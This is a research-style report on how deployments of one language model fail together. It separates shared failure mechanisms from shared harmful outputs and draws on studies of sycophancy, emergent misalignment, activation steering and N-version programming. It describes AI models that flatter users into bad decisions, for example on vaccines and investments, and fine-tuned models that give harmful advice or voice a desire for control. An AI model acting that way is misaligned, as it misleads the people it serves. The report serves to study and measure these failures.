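# Shared Failure Mechanisms and Shared Harmful Outputs in Personalized AI Deployments

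## What it means for many deployments of one model to fail together

A single large language model can answer millions of people at once, so a flaw in the model can reach many of them, though not always in the same form. Suppose that a million people each describe an investment idea to an AI assistant, and every assistant says the idea is sound. Some users hear that this is a good time to buy gold, and others hear that it is a good time to sell. Many of them lose money, but because some buy while others sell, much of the effect on the price of gold cancels out. Now suppose that the million assistants all recommend selling the same asset on the same morning. If the users act on the advice, the price drops for everyone who holds the asset, including people who have never used an assistant.

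The phrase "correlated failure" can be confusing because it fits both cases. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar describes a white paper in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across many industries and countries at once. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), if current trends continue, many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar models and therefore share failure modes, security holes and biases. Research on algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, makes a stronger claim. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes the work of Kleinberg and Raghavan, a model's errors become perfectly correlated when several institutions use it. This holds when three banks run the same scoring model on the same loan applicant, because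 the model gets the same input each time and makes the same mistake. But an assistant that knows its user rarely gets the same input twice, so two people who use one model may or may not get the same output.

### Four ways to personalize a model

A deployment is one running use of a model with its own context, which is the text the model receives before it answers. Examples include a user's assistant, a company's configured product, or a single agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Personalization is anything that makes deployments of one model differ. It can change the context or the weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns text into more text.

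A user profile changes the model's context. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built profiles from ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences, and attached them to the user's question as ordinary prose. They write the model's answer as *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*q* | *c*), where *q* is the question, *c* the personal context and θ the weights. Two users who ask the same question have different *c* but the same θ.

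Memory works in much the same way, except that software selects the text. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a routing step first decided whether a question called for earlier conversations. If it did, the system picked the passages most similar to the question and placed them before it. Commercial memory draws on more than earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail as sources. A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming goes through old conversations and keeps a summary of the user up to date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the task as serving hundreds of millions of users. In one of its demonstrations, a diver asked what to buy for automatic flash metering under water. ChatGPT produced a general checklist of parts without memory, but named one particular trigger for the diver's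 camera and housing when it had memory.

The available descriptions suggest that such a system receives information about the diver as part of its input, rather than learning it as a model learns during training. OpenAI says that relevant information from past conversations may be added to new ones, as custom instructions are. In Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a security researcher found an earlier version's saved memories in a section of the system prompt, so at least that version kept them as text. OpenAI may also train on chats from personal accounts unless the user switches this off, but that training changes models that everyone uses.

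A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The operator, the company that builds a product on someone else's model, usually writes it. A bank and a tutoring service can run the same model under very different prompts, and the weights don't change here either. Different prompts make the two assistants less alike, but each prompt also reduces variety within a product, because all of its customers get the same instructions.

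Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training on a user's or customer's data. The most thorough version, which *Aplaud* (2026) classes as full-parameter personalization, retrains all the weights and produces a separate model for each user. Methods that need fewer resources give each user a small module of extra weights on top of a common base. According to *Latent Personal Memory* (2026), LoRA, a widely known method of this type, still modifies the base model and may degrade its general reasoning. Separate modules can also share flaws. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025), a second network generates each user's module directly from a profile or history, with no training for that user, so a defect in that network could reach every module it makes.

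Profiles, memory and system prompts do not change the trained model, so any tendency to fail that training produced remains. Fine-tuning may or may not remove that tendency. Even a fully retrained copy starts from the shared base and probably keeps whatever the new data did not counteract.

### Sycophancy

The reassuring assistants in the first example show sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user when the case calls for correction or resistance. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies often counted any agreement as sycophancy, although a model should agree with a true claim. They first label the user's claim (valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or unverifiable) and only then judge whether the response should have pushed back. By that standard,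 not all of a million reassuring assistants have failed, because some of the users had good ideas.

Other researchers define sycophancy differently. Wang and colleagues separate agreement sycophancy, where the model fails to correct a user who is clearly at fault, from perspective sycophancy, where it gives up a neutral stance for one that suits the user. In *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, sycophancy can concern facts, values or the user's own past, as when an assistant confirms a "memory" that its store does not contain. *OP-Bench* counts deference as sycophancy only where personalization leads to it. The broader definition of Bhattacharjee and colleagues is more useful for comparing deployments, because it allows researchers to test whether personalization makes sycophancy more common. It did in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues and in those by Wang and colleagues.

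Sycophancy is a good test case because the wrong answer depends on the person asking. The same process inside the model, deference to the user's stated view, produces "buy" for one user and "sell" for another.

### Common cause and common mode

Engineers encountered this problem long before AI assistants existed, usually when a backup failed along with the system it was backing up. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines such failures in its online dictionary, Electropedia. The entry *common cause failures* (2015) covers failures of several items that would otherwise be considered independent but fail from a single cause. The entry *common mode failures* (2024) covers "failures of different items characterized by the same failure mode". Electropedia defines a failure mode as the manner in which a failure occurs. In software, an example is a timeout that fires too early.

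According to the notes to the two entries, common mode failures can have different causes, but they can also be common cause failures. The two categories therefore overlap, though either type of failure can occur without the other.

Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe a pair of pressure sensors that can fail together because solids block the pipe that feeds both, or because someone has miscalibrated them. A blocked pipe tends to give both sensors the same false reading. A careless technician might leave one reading too high and the other too low, so that a common cause produces two different failure modes. If corrosion makes one sensor read low and bad wiring makes the other read low, the two failures have the same mode but different causes.

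Rausand and Lundteigen also divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several items to the root cause. Their list of coupling factors includes "same software." For assistants, the root cause might be training that rewarded agreement, and the coupling factor might be the weights they all share.

The IEC's terms would work well enough for AI if everyone used them in the IEC's sense, but definitions vary. In *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, Jones (2012) of NASA treats common mode failure as a type of common cause failure in which two systems fail in the same way for the same reason. EWICS, a European group on the reliability of industrial computer systems, takes the opposite position on cause. Its definition, reproduced in CIPedia's *Common Mode Failure*, says the failure has a certain effect "but results from different causes". The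 IEC's own usage is also inconsistent, since the entry *common mode failure* (2014) in its nuclear vocabulary adopts an International Atomic Energy Agency definition that requires a single cause. CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure* lists the two terms as synonyms.

This report uses plainer words to avoid the dispute. A mechanism is the process inside the model or its training that turns an input into a failure. This is close to the IEC's older definition of a *failure mechanism* (2015) as a process that leads to failure and may be physical or logical. Mechanism correlation is the degree to which deployments fail together because they share a mechanism, whether or not their outputs match. Output correlation is the degree to which deployments say or do the same thing for any reason.

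Two probabilities help to keep these apart. The joint failure rate is the probability that two deployments both fail. Agreement given joint failure is the probability that they produce the same wrong output, given that both fail. Multiplied together, they give the chance of an identical mistake:

Pr(same wrong output) = Pr(both fail) × Pr(same output | both fail)

Take two assistants that each fail on 10 percent of questions. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 percent. Suppose that both in fact fail on 8 percent. Where the fault is sycophancy and the users hold different views, the wrong answers might coincide in only one joint failure out of twenty, so that the two assistants make an identical mistake on 0.4 percent of questions. Where the fault is a false belief that the model absorbed in training, they might coincide in nineteen out of twenty, which makes 7.6 percent.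 The numbers are invented, but someone who looked only at the joint failure rate would see 8 percent both times and could not tell the two situations apart. (Nor does a high joint failure rate prove a shared mechanism, since some questions are simply hard.)

### The four combinations

Deployments that fail may or may not share a mechanism, and may or may not share an output.

| | Same output | Different outputs |
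|---|---|---|
| **Shared mechanism** | Trading agents that run on one model believe the same false news report, and all sell the same asset | Assistants that run on one model each tell their user that the user's own investment idea is sound |
| **No shared mechanism** | Three assistants wrongly recommend selling the same asset: one follows a badly written system prompt, one relies on an outdated memory, one misreads a table of prices | One assistant gets a date in a contract wrong; another invents a court case |

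The trading agents are the standard example of correlated failure, and the example has some experimental support. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested language-model agents in simulated financial markets. When the agents received adversarial information, tracking error rose to between five and seven times its level in a baseline with noise alone, which the paper attributes to agents failing at the same time. However, the agents did not all run on one model. Two very capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company, so buying from several suppliers may be a poor remedy.

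The trading agents and the flattering assistants also differ in when they fail. Jones notes that a design defect can make two systems fail at different times, whereas a single external event affects both at once. A false news report is such an event. Sycophancy is more like a design defect, because it is present in every deployment and causes a failure whenever a user asks the assistant's opinion of a bad idea.

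People tend to forget that deployments can produce the same output from different causes. Anyone who saw only the three recommendations to sell would suspect a common fault, look for it in the model, and find nothing there. Repairing the system prompt would stop only one of the three assistants from recommending a sale. Experiments on coordination games give a clearer example. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes models that choose the same action by default from models that choose it because matching is rewarded, a difference that the action alone does not reveal. With no incentive either way, the models' choices were already far more uniform than those of human players. The models did better than the humans when matching was rewarded, but worse when diverging was rewarded.

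It can be hard to tell whether real failures share a cause. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Different companies built these models, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that the companies train on heavily overlapping data, so the errors may have a common cause.

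Both correlations differ from contagion, in which failure spreads because deployments influence one another. The ISO definition in IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* excludes contagion by requiring that the failures "are not consequences of each other". Two assistants that share weights can fail together without ever exchanging a message, whereas contagion can occur even between quite different models if one passes its error to the other.

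It is unclear whether a catastrophe from simultaneous failures requires many deployments to produce the same harmful output, or only to share a failure mechanism. A crash in the price of one asset seems to require many identical outputs, but other large harms might occur even if a million people each acted on a different piece of bad advice. The effect of personalization is also uncertain. It might make outputs more varied without changing the shared mechanism, but personal context can make sycophancy more frequent, which might raise the joint failure rate, and users with similar profiles may get similar answers.

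## What counts as the same mechanism and what counts as the same output

Whether two deployments did the same thing depends on how specifically we describe what they did. Suppose two parents ask their assistants about a measles vaccine. One parent fears it, and her assistant tells her it is unsafe. The other thinks it is so safe that even his newborn should have it today, and his assistant tells him to go ahead. If we record only that each assistant agreed with its user, we count one output, but if we record what each said about the vaccine, we count two.

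A researcher could make output correlation as high or as low as they liked by changing how specifically they describe the outputs. Nearly all answers match if the description is "a paragraph of English", while requiring identical wording makes nearly every answer unique. Mechanisms have the same problem, since all language model failures share a mechanism if it is described as "predicting the next piece of text", but no two share one if it is defined as the exact series of numbers the model computed while producing the output.

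### Describing outputs by their effects

A workable rule is to compare outputs by their effect on whatever could be harmed. The researcher first names the thing at risk, such as the share of children in a town who are vaccinated, the price of a bond or the result of an election. Two outputs then count as the same if they shift it in the same direction by a similar amount, even if their wording is very different.

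If the harm at issue is lower vaccination coverage, "the vaccine is unsafe" and "there's no hurry, the appointment can wait a year" count as the same output, because both lower coverage. The two parents' answers count as different outputs, because one lowers coverage and the other raises it.

Exact wording is too narrow a test for whether two outputs are the same, because a model can rephrase bad advice without making it less harmful. "It agreed with the user" doesn't work either, because it describes how the output relates to what the user said, not the output alone. The mechanism produces that relation, so a researcher who classifies outputs this way is already measuring the mechanism.

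This rule can be hard to apply because effects are harder to observe than words, and a sentence that frightens one reader may amuse another. It can also be abused by defining the thing at risk too broadly. If it is "human welfare", every harmful output lowers it, so all harmful outputs count as the same. To prevent this, the thing at risk should be something that the outputs act on together before the damage is done, as many sales act on one price, and not a total of separate losses added up later. By this standard, a million private delusions that chatbots have encouraged are not one output, even if they share a few themes, unless those themes affect something beyond each user. Some cases fall in between, such as private medical mistakes, which affect other patients once they fill the hospital.

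### Three levels at which deployments can share a mechanism

Deployments can share a mechanism at the level of the training pressure, the internal representation, or the rule from input to output.

Training pressure is whatever in training rewarded the failure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for it in three datasets of people's choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators in five countries. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavored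 it.

Automated judges can also push models towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on 20 such rubrics, one at a time. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases, against 36.9 percent when the rubrics favored the opposite values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Two companies that train on the same votes or use similar judges could therefore share a pressure towards agreement, though it may be weak.

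An internal representation is the form a behavior takes inside the model. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. A behavior often corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of change in those numbers. Researchers can add this pattern to the activations or subtract it, which they call steering. Two deployments share a mechanism at this level if the same direction, or the same component of the model, produces the failure in both.

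An outsider can observe the rule that links a model's input to its output. For sycophancy the rule is roughly *y* = *v*, where *y* is the output and *v* is the user's view, whatever that view is. Models can follow the same rule even if they have nothing else in common. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from five companies and found that placing a user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all of them, but nobody has shown that the models do this in the same way internally.

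Assistants that differ only in profile, memory or system prompt have the same representations, and the context determines which become active. Fine-tuned copies are harder to classify because further training could have given each a different failure mechanism.

### Evidence from inside models

Most of the evidence on fine-tuned copies concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance. They compared the copies with the original using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features. One feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters,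 was more active in every misaligned copy than in the original, and this increase alone distinguished the misaligned copies from the aligned ones. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the copies.

The copies still misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. This is nearly a pure case of a shared mechanism with different outputs, but the copies also differed in which lesser features became active. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost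 to normal.

Features of this kind seem to exist before the harmful training starts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and used the difference in activations to define a small set of "persona" directions. Blocking those directions throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Nadaf also compared three copies of the model that other researchers had trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Their activations had shifted in similar ways, scoring 0.90 on an index of similarity, against 0.11 for random modifications. However, the blocked model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice in its training data,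 so the procedure may have removed its ability to play a bad adviser at all.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components. They trained three copies of a smaller Qwen model on the same three subjects and ranked 368 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five of every copy. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model:

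| Copy trained on | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures come from nine prompts with 16 answers each. A further experiment moved the output of the three shared heads from one copy into another, where it had 59 to 119 percent of the effect of that copy's own heads. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than location alone, because two copies could use the same head for different purposes.

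Both Qwen studies compared copies of one base model, and the direction they found may be only part of the mechanism. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a second process that accompanies the shift towards a malicious character.

The evidence suggests that sycophancy involves several mechanisms. Work on persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits, has treated sycophancy as a single trait, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) claims that off-the-shelf persona vectors rival vectors made specifically to steer sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) instead separated agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise of the user. It used sums and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew, varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the answer contained praise,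 and computed a direction for each behavior.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and true agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. Steering along the direction for false agreement changed that behavior by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and the more affected of the other two by 1.0. The behaviors were less separable in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering along the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

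An assistant that confirms a wrong sum and one that overpraises a bad poem may both be called sycophantic without sharing a representation. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a single sycophancy vector can still appear to work because a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with the separate direction for each behavior, so applying it shifts the model's activations a little along each one.

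### Two tests for a shared mechanism

One test is to intervene on the suspected mechanism and see whether the failure goes away in every deployment. The experiment with the replaced heads is one such test, and its column for random heads matters as much as the main result.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) shows how results can mislead without such a control. Syed fine-tuned small models from four families on the same insecure code and counted how many of 115 prompts unrelated to programming they answered with code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction removed between 21 and 51 of these answers, and in three of the four families random directions removed far fewer. Directions taken from another family removed between 13 and 46 in half of the pairings, but random or unrelated directions of the same size did about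 as well. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like proof that the families share a mechanism, when the models may simply have been easy to disrupt.

Broad repairs are also poor tests of whether two failures share a mechanism, because the same repair can fix failures with different causes. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that retraining on good answers reduced emergent misalignment to almost nothing in most cases, regardless of the task that had caused it.

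The intervention test can also miss a mechanism that is there. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, put a Gemma-2 model through 948 situations involving social pressure and prompted it to agree out of warmth, for approval, or to avoid conflict. A classifier that saw only the text was right 57.8 percent of the time, but the model's activations separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onward. Adding the relevant directions to a neutral run reproduced most of the behavior for warmth and for approval. Removing them from a sycophantic run changed the behavior by less than 7 percent, apparently because the model stores the same information in several places. (The paper's abstract credits the three modes with distinct attention circuitry, though its detailed findings put them largely on the same heads.)

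The timing of an intervention also matters. In Nadaf's experiment, blocking the persona directions during training prevented all misalignment, but blocking them in an already misaligned copy removed only 36 percent of it. A researcher who intervened only after training might have concluded that most of the failure had another source.

The other test is to swap the user and see whether the output changes as expected for the proposed mechanism. A user with the opposite view should get the opposite answer if the mechanism is deference, but the same answer if it is a false belief. Preference-inversion experiments, which reverse what the user prefers, use the same logic.

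Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, ran this test on Llama-3-8B with 25 topics, prompting the model to talk like a friend. The user stated a view in one conversation and the opposite view in another. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model agreed with both sides, about 93 percent of the time on average. It also agreed 90 percent of the time with users who said books are better than movies, but it disagreed about as often with users who preferred movies. The model therefore seems to have had a stable preference for books, which would have looked like sycophancy if Buchan had tested only one side.

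A successful swap shows how the model's output depends on its input, but not what happens inside the model. For example, the model agreed with users on both sides of a question about the ethics of zoos, in 73 percent of trials for one side and 87 percent for the other. Yet a steering vector that sharply reduced agreement on the other two-sided topics had much less effect on this one (24 percent, against the 72 Buchan had predicted). Buchan suspects that training had given the model a value of its own that looks like sycophancy in its outputs. The swap also doesn't show where a false belief came from. If the answer stays the same for every user, two deployments may share one belief from training, or each may have picked it up from a separate document.

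### Hard cases

Whether two outputs count as the same depends on what is at risk. Suppose a brother and sister are arguing over their late mother's house, and each asks an assistant and is told that the other is being unreasonable. The two answers are different outputs if the division of the estate is at risk, since they push it in opposite directions, but the same output if the risk is to the chance of settling without a lawsuit, which both answers lower. The mechanism is the same in either case, because the assistant sides with whichever sibling is asking, and swapping the siblings would swap the advice. Buchan's model did this with cats and dogs, though an assistant would have more reason to be careful about a family lawsuit.

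The reverse can happen in an election, where different messages can have the same effect. One voter's assistant talks about taxes, another's talks about crime, and a third tells a supporter of the rival candidate that the race is already decided and voting is a waste of time. All three help the same candidate, so they count as one output when the election result is at risk. Comparing the wording would miss this. It would also fail to distinguish a sycophantic assistant from a biased one in the swap test, where the tester changes the voter's party. The sycophantic assistant switches candidates, while the biased assistant keeps its candidate and changes its arguments. Both produce new text, so the tester has to compare the effect on the vote to tell them apart.

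The hardest case is two models that both abandon an answer when the user objects, one because it defers and the other because it never knew the answer. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*. They asked three models multiple-choice questions from two datasets in six languages, then challenged the answers in four ways, such as saying that most people disagree. They call it "true sycophancy" when a model drops a correct answer and "uninformed deference" when it drops a wrong one.

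Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 64.6 percent of trials on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 52.1 percent of trials on a multilingual test of academic knowledge. Pokharel and Agrawal describe these totals as similar, though they are 12.5 percentage points apart. Correct answers made up 36 percent of those Llama dropped and 54 percent of those Qwen dropped. The closest totals both come from the third model, GPT 5.4 mini, which changed its answer in 31.2 percent of trials on one dataset and 32.7 percent on the other. Its shares of correct answers among those dropped were also close, at 53 and 57 percent. The study shows that one sycophancy rate can cover two kinds of failure, but it doesn't contain a striking example of equal rates with opposite causes.

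Its labels are also less precise than they appear. If a model guesses the right answer to a multiple-choice question and then changes it, the method records true sycophancy. And 40 to 45 percent of the cases of uninformed deference ended on the correct answer, so those outputs were harmless. The challenges never named an alternative, so a model could not adopt the user's answer. Naming one would separate the two mechanisms better, because a deferential model should switch to the user's answer, while an uncertain model's answers should spread across the options, at least if it does not treat the suggestion as evidence.

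### Is the distinction only a choice of words?

Relabeling different answers as the same output doesn't change their consequences. A skeptic might object that the distinction between shared mechanisms and shared outputs is only a matter of labeling, because a million different answers become one output if "you are right" counts as the output. Mechanism correlation would then count as output correlation.

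Suppose a million assistants each give bad advice that persuades a user to buy or sell one share of the same company. If the fault is sycophancy and the users' views are independent and evenly split, purchases and sales nearly cancel, leaving a net order of roughly a thousand shares, the square root of a million. If the fault is a false report that every assistant relies on, all the users sell, and the net order is a million shares. The same number of people received bad advice in both cases. Labeling every sycophantic answer "you are right" would class them as the same output, but anyone predicting the price would still have to distinguish the users who wanted to buy from those who wanted to sell.

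The two faults also need different repairs. An operator can correct the false report, move some users to a model that does not rely on it, or block the recommendation it leads to. These repairs would do little about sycophancy, because there is no single recommendation to block and another sycophantic model would tell the same user the same thing. Reducing sycophancy requires changing how the model responds to the user's view, which has side effects. Buchan's steering vector reduced agreement on the seven two-sided topics by 89 percent, but it also reduced agreement with plain truths, such as the Earth being round, by 14 percent.

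The evidence on repairs is weaker than the argument from effects. Pokharel and Agrawal tested a separate remedy for each type of failure, which gained at most 0.39 percentage points over the best single remedy. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to work through the question in English first, helped whether or not it had started with the right answer. Two mechanisms can therefore respond to one repair, at least when the repair is a line in a prompt. An operator could diversify the outputs by moving half of its users to a model that relies on the opposite false report. The share price would hardly move, but every user would still get bad advice.

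## How the two correlations are measured

Measuring correlated failure requires a table of answers, with a row for each question and a column for each deployment. Suppose two deployments answer 1,000 questions. Both are wrong on 80, and on 48 of those they give the same wrong answer. The joint failure rate is 80/1,000, or 0.08, and agreement given joint failure is 48/80, or 0.6. Their product, the chance of an identical mistake, is 0.048.

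Many studies report the error correlation instead. To compute it, researchers record each failure as 1 and each success as 0, then correlate the two columns. If each deployment fails with probability *p* and both fail with probability *J*, the error correlation is

ρ = (*J* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

If failures are independent, both deployments fail with probability *p*² and ρ is 0; if the deployments always fail together, ρ is 1. The formula does not include how often the deployments agree when both fail, so two assistants can have an error correlation of 1 without ever giving the same wrong answer. A study that reports only ρ therefore covers only one of the two correlations.

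### A flaw that may or may not be present

Suppose a developer releases a model that has a flaw with probability 0.1. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the flaw is present, each deployment fails at a certain task with probability 0.5. If it is absent, each fails with probability 0.01. In either case, the deployments fail independently of one another.

*p* = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059

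*J* = 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0251

ρ = (0.0251 − 0.059²) / (0.059 × 0.941) ≈ 0.39

Two independent deployments with the same mean failure rate of 5.9 percent would fail together 0.35 percent of the time. These deployments fail together 2.5 percent of the time, about seven times as often.

If a million deployments attempt the task, the expected number of failures is 59,000, but the actual number will never be close to that. About 500,000 deployments fail if the flaw is present, and about 10,000 if it is absent. An insurer that set aside money for 59,000 claims would have about six times what it needed in 90% of cases, and less than an eighth of what it needed in the other 10%.

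The correlation exists only because nobody knows whether the model has the flaw. An engineer who found the flaw in the weights would know that each deployment fails independently with probability 0.5, so learning that one had failed would not change her estimate for the next. For her the correlation is zero, yet about half a million deployments still fail. When the model is known to be flawed, a low correlation therefore doesn't mean that few deployments will fail.

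In general, the joint failure rate exceeds *p*² by the variance of the failure probability, which here is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.01)², or about 0.022. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the same relation for programs that different people write to one specification. For each input, they considered the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Programs chosen at random fail independently only if that proportion is the same for practically every input. If half of the programmers' programs would fail on some inputs and almost none would fail on others, the programs will tend to fail together, even if the programmers never met.

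Agreement given joint failure does not affect how many deployments fail, but it determines how many of them make the same mistake:

| | Agreement of 0.6 | Agreement of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two given deployments make the same mistake | 1.5% | 0.025% |
| Failures among a million deployments if the flaw is present | about 500,000 | about 500,000 |
| Deployments that give the most common wrong answer | about 375,000 | 5,000 to 50,000 |

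The last row follows because agreement given joint failure is the sum of the squared shares of the different wrong answers. For the sum to reach 0.6, one answer must account for about three quarters of the failures. A sum of 0.01 could mean a hundred equally common wrong answers, each given by 5,000 deployments, and no single answer could account for more than a tenth of the failures. The error correlation is 0.39 in both columns.

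### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Much of the theory comes from N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. Several teams separately write the same program, a computer runs every version on each input, and a majority vote decides the output. The method works best if the versions fail independently, because then two of them will rarely be wrong at once.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, doubted that separately written programs fail independently. They argued that people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work alone. To test this, they had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, but they could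 consult the same reference books, as programmers at separate companies would. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the versions shared.

The versions then ran on a million random inputs. For each input, a version produced 241 true-or-false results, and Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any result differed from a reference program's or if the version crashed. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But as many as eight versions failed on the same input. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that reworks the figures.

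Knight and Leveson were concerned with common mode failure, which they defined as "identical incorrect output given the same input". But they compared each version's output with that of the reference program, not with the other versions' outputs. If one version got the first of the 241 results wrong and another got the last one wrong, that counted as a joint failure. Their main finding therefore concerns the joint failure rate, not how often versions that failed together gave the same incorrect output.

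Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, define coincident failures as those in which two or more versions respond incorrectly to the same test, whether or not their results are similar. Eckhardt and Lee had already used "coincident errors" for both similar and dissimilar results, after complaining that "correlated" seemed to mean different things to different authors.

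### What a majority vote can catch

A majority vote detects wrong answers that differ from each other but accepts identical ones. Suppose three versions compute a number, the right answer is 7, and two of them fail. If the outputs are 7, 4 and 9, no two agree, and the system can raise an alarm. If the outputs are 7, 4 and 4, the vote picks 4 and nobody notices the error.

N-version researchers disagreed about whether a system has failed when it signals an error instead of giving a wrong result. A critic named Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson had counted too many failures, because a voting system gives a wrong result only when the errors are both simultaneous and similar. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that by this standard any program would be perfectly reliable if it aborted every time.

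Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson's original paper describes the Airbus A310, which used two programs to control its slats and flaps. If the programs disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red if they disagreed. In such systems, different wrong answers cause a delay, but identical ones could cause an accident. An anti-missile system that stops during an attack has failed, whether its programs gave the same wrong answer or different ones. Eckhardt and Lee had systems like this in mind, so they counted every joint failure.

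The number of possible answers also affects how often wrong answers agree. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, point out that if a program can only answer yes or no, all wrong answers must agree. Agreement given joint failure is then 1, and a vote among three versions can never detect a failure by finding three different answers. They also show that if there are *r* possible answers, failures are independent and all wrong answers are equally likely, adding versions helps only when each version is right more than 1/*r* of the time. Below that, adding versions makes the system less reliable.

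In practice, some wrong answers are more likely than others. McAllister and colleagues warn that when one wrong answer is much more likely than the rest, a program with many possible outputs behaves as if it had only a few. The same should hold for language models. A model can write almost anything, but if a false belief makes one wrong answer much more likely, its deployments should agree nearly as often as if they were answering yes-or-no questions.

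Joint failures reduced the benefit of voting in the missile experiment but did not eliminate it. Single versions failed on an average of 0.0007 of inputs, and systems of three versions failed on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, the three-version systems would have failed on roughly 0.0000015.

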